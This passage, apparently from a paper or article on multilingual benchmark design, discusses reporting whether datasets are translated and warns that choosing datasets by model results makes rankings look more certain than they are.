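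The table should also show, beside the dataset count, whether the texts are translated. In their survey of multilingual benchmarks, Uppadhyay and colleagues found that the text was translated from English in 56% of dataset-language pairs and originally written in the language in 36%. The table could also include the number of non-redundant groups of datasets, which Gjorgjevikj and colleagues calculate for their evidence score.

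Some benchmark designers will still want a single ranking from a smaller set of datasets. Neuhof and Benjamini warn that anyone who uses model results to select datasets, for example by removing those that give uncertain ranks, should use separate data for the final ranking. Otherwise the ranking will look more certain than it is. Uemura and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing Lite's datasets by language coverage, but their choice still determined which of two closely matched models came first.
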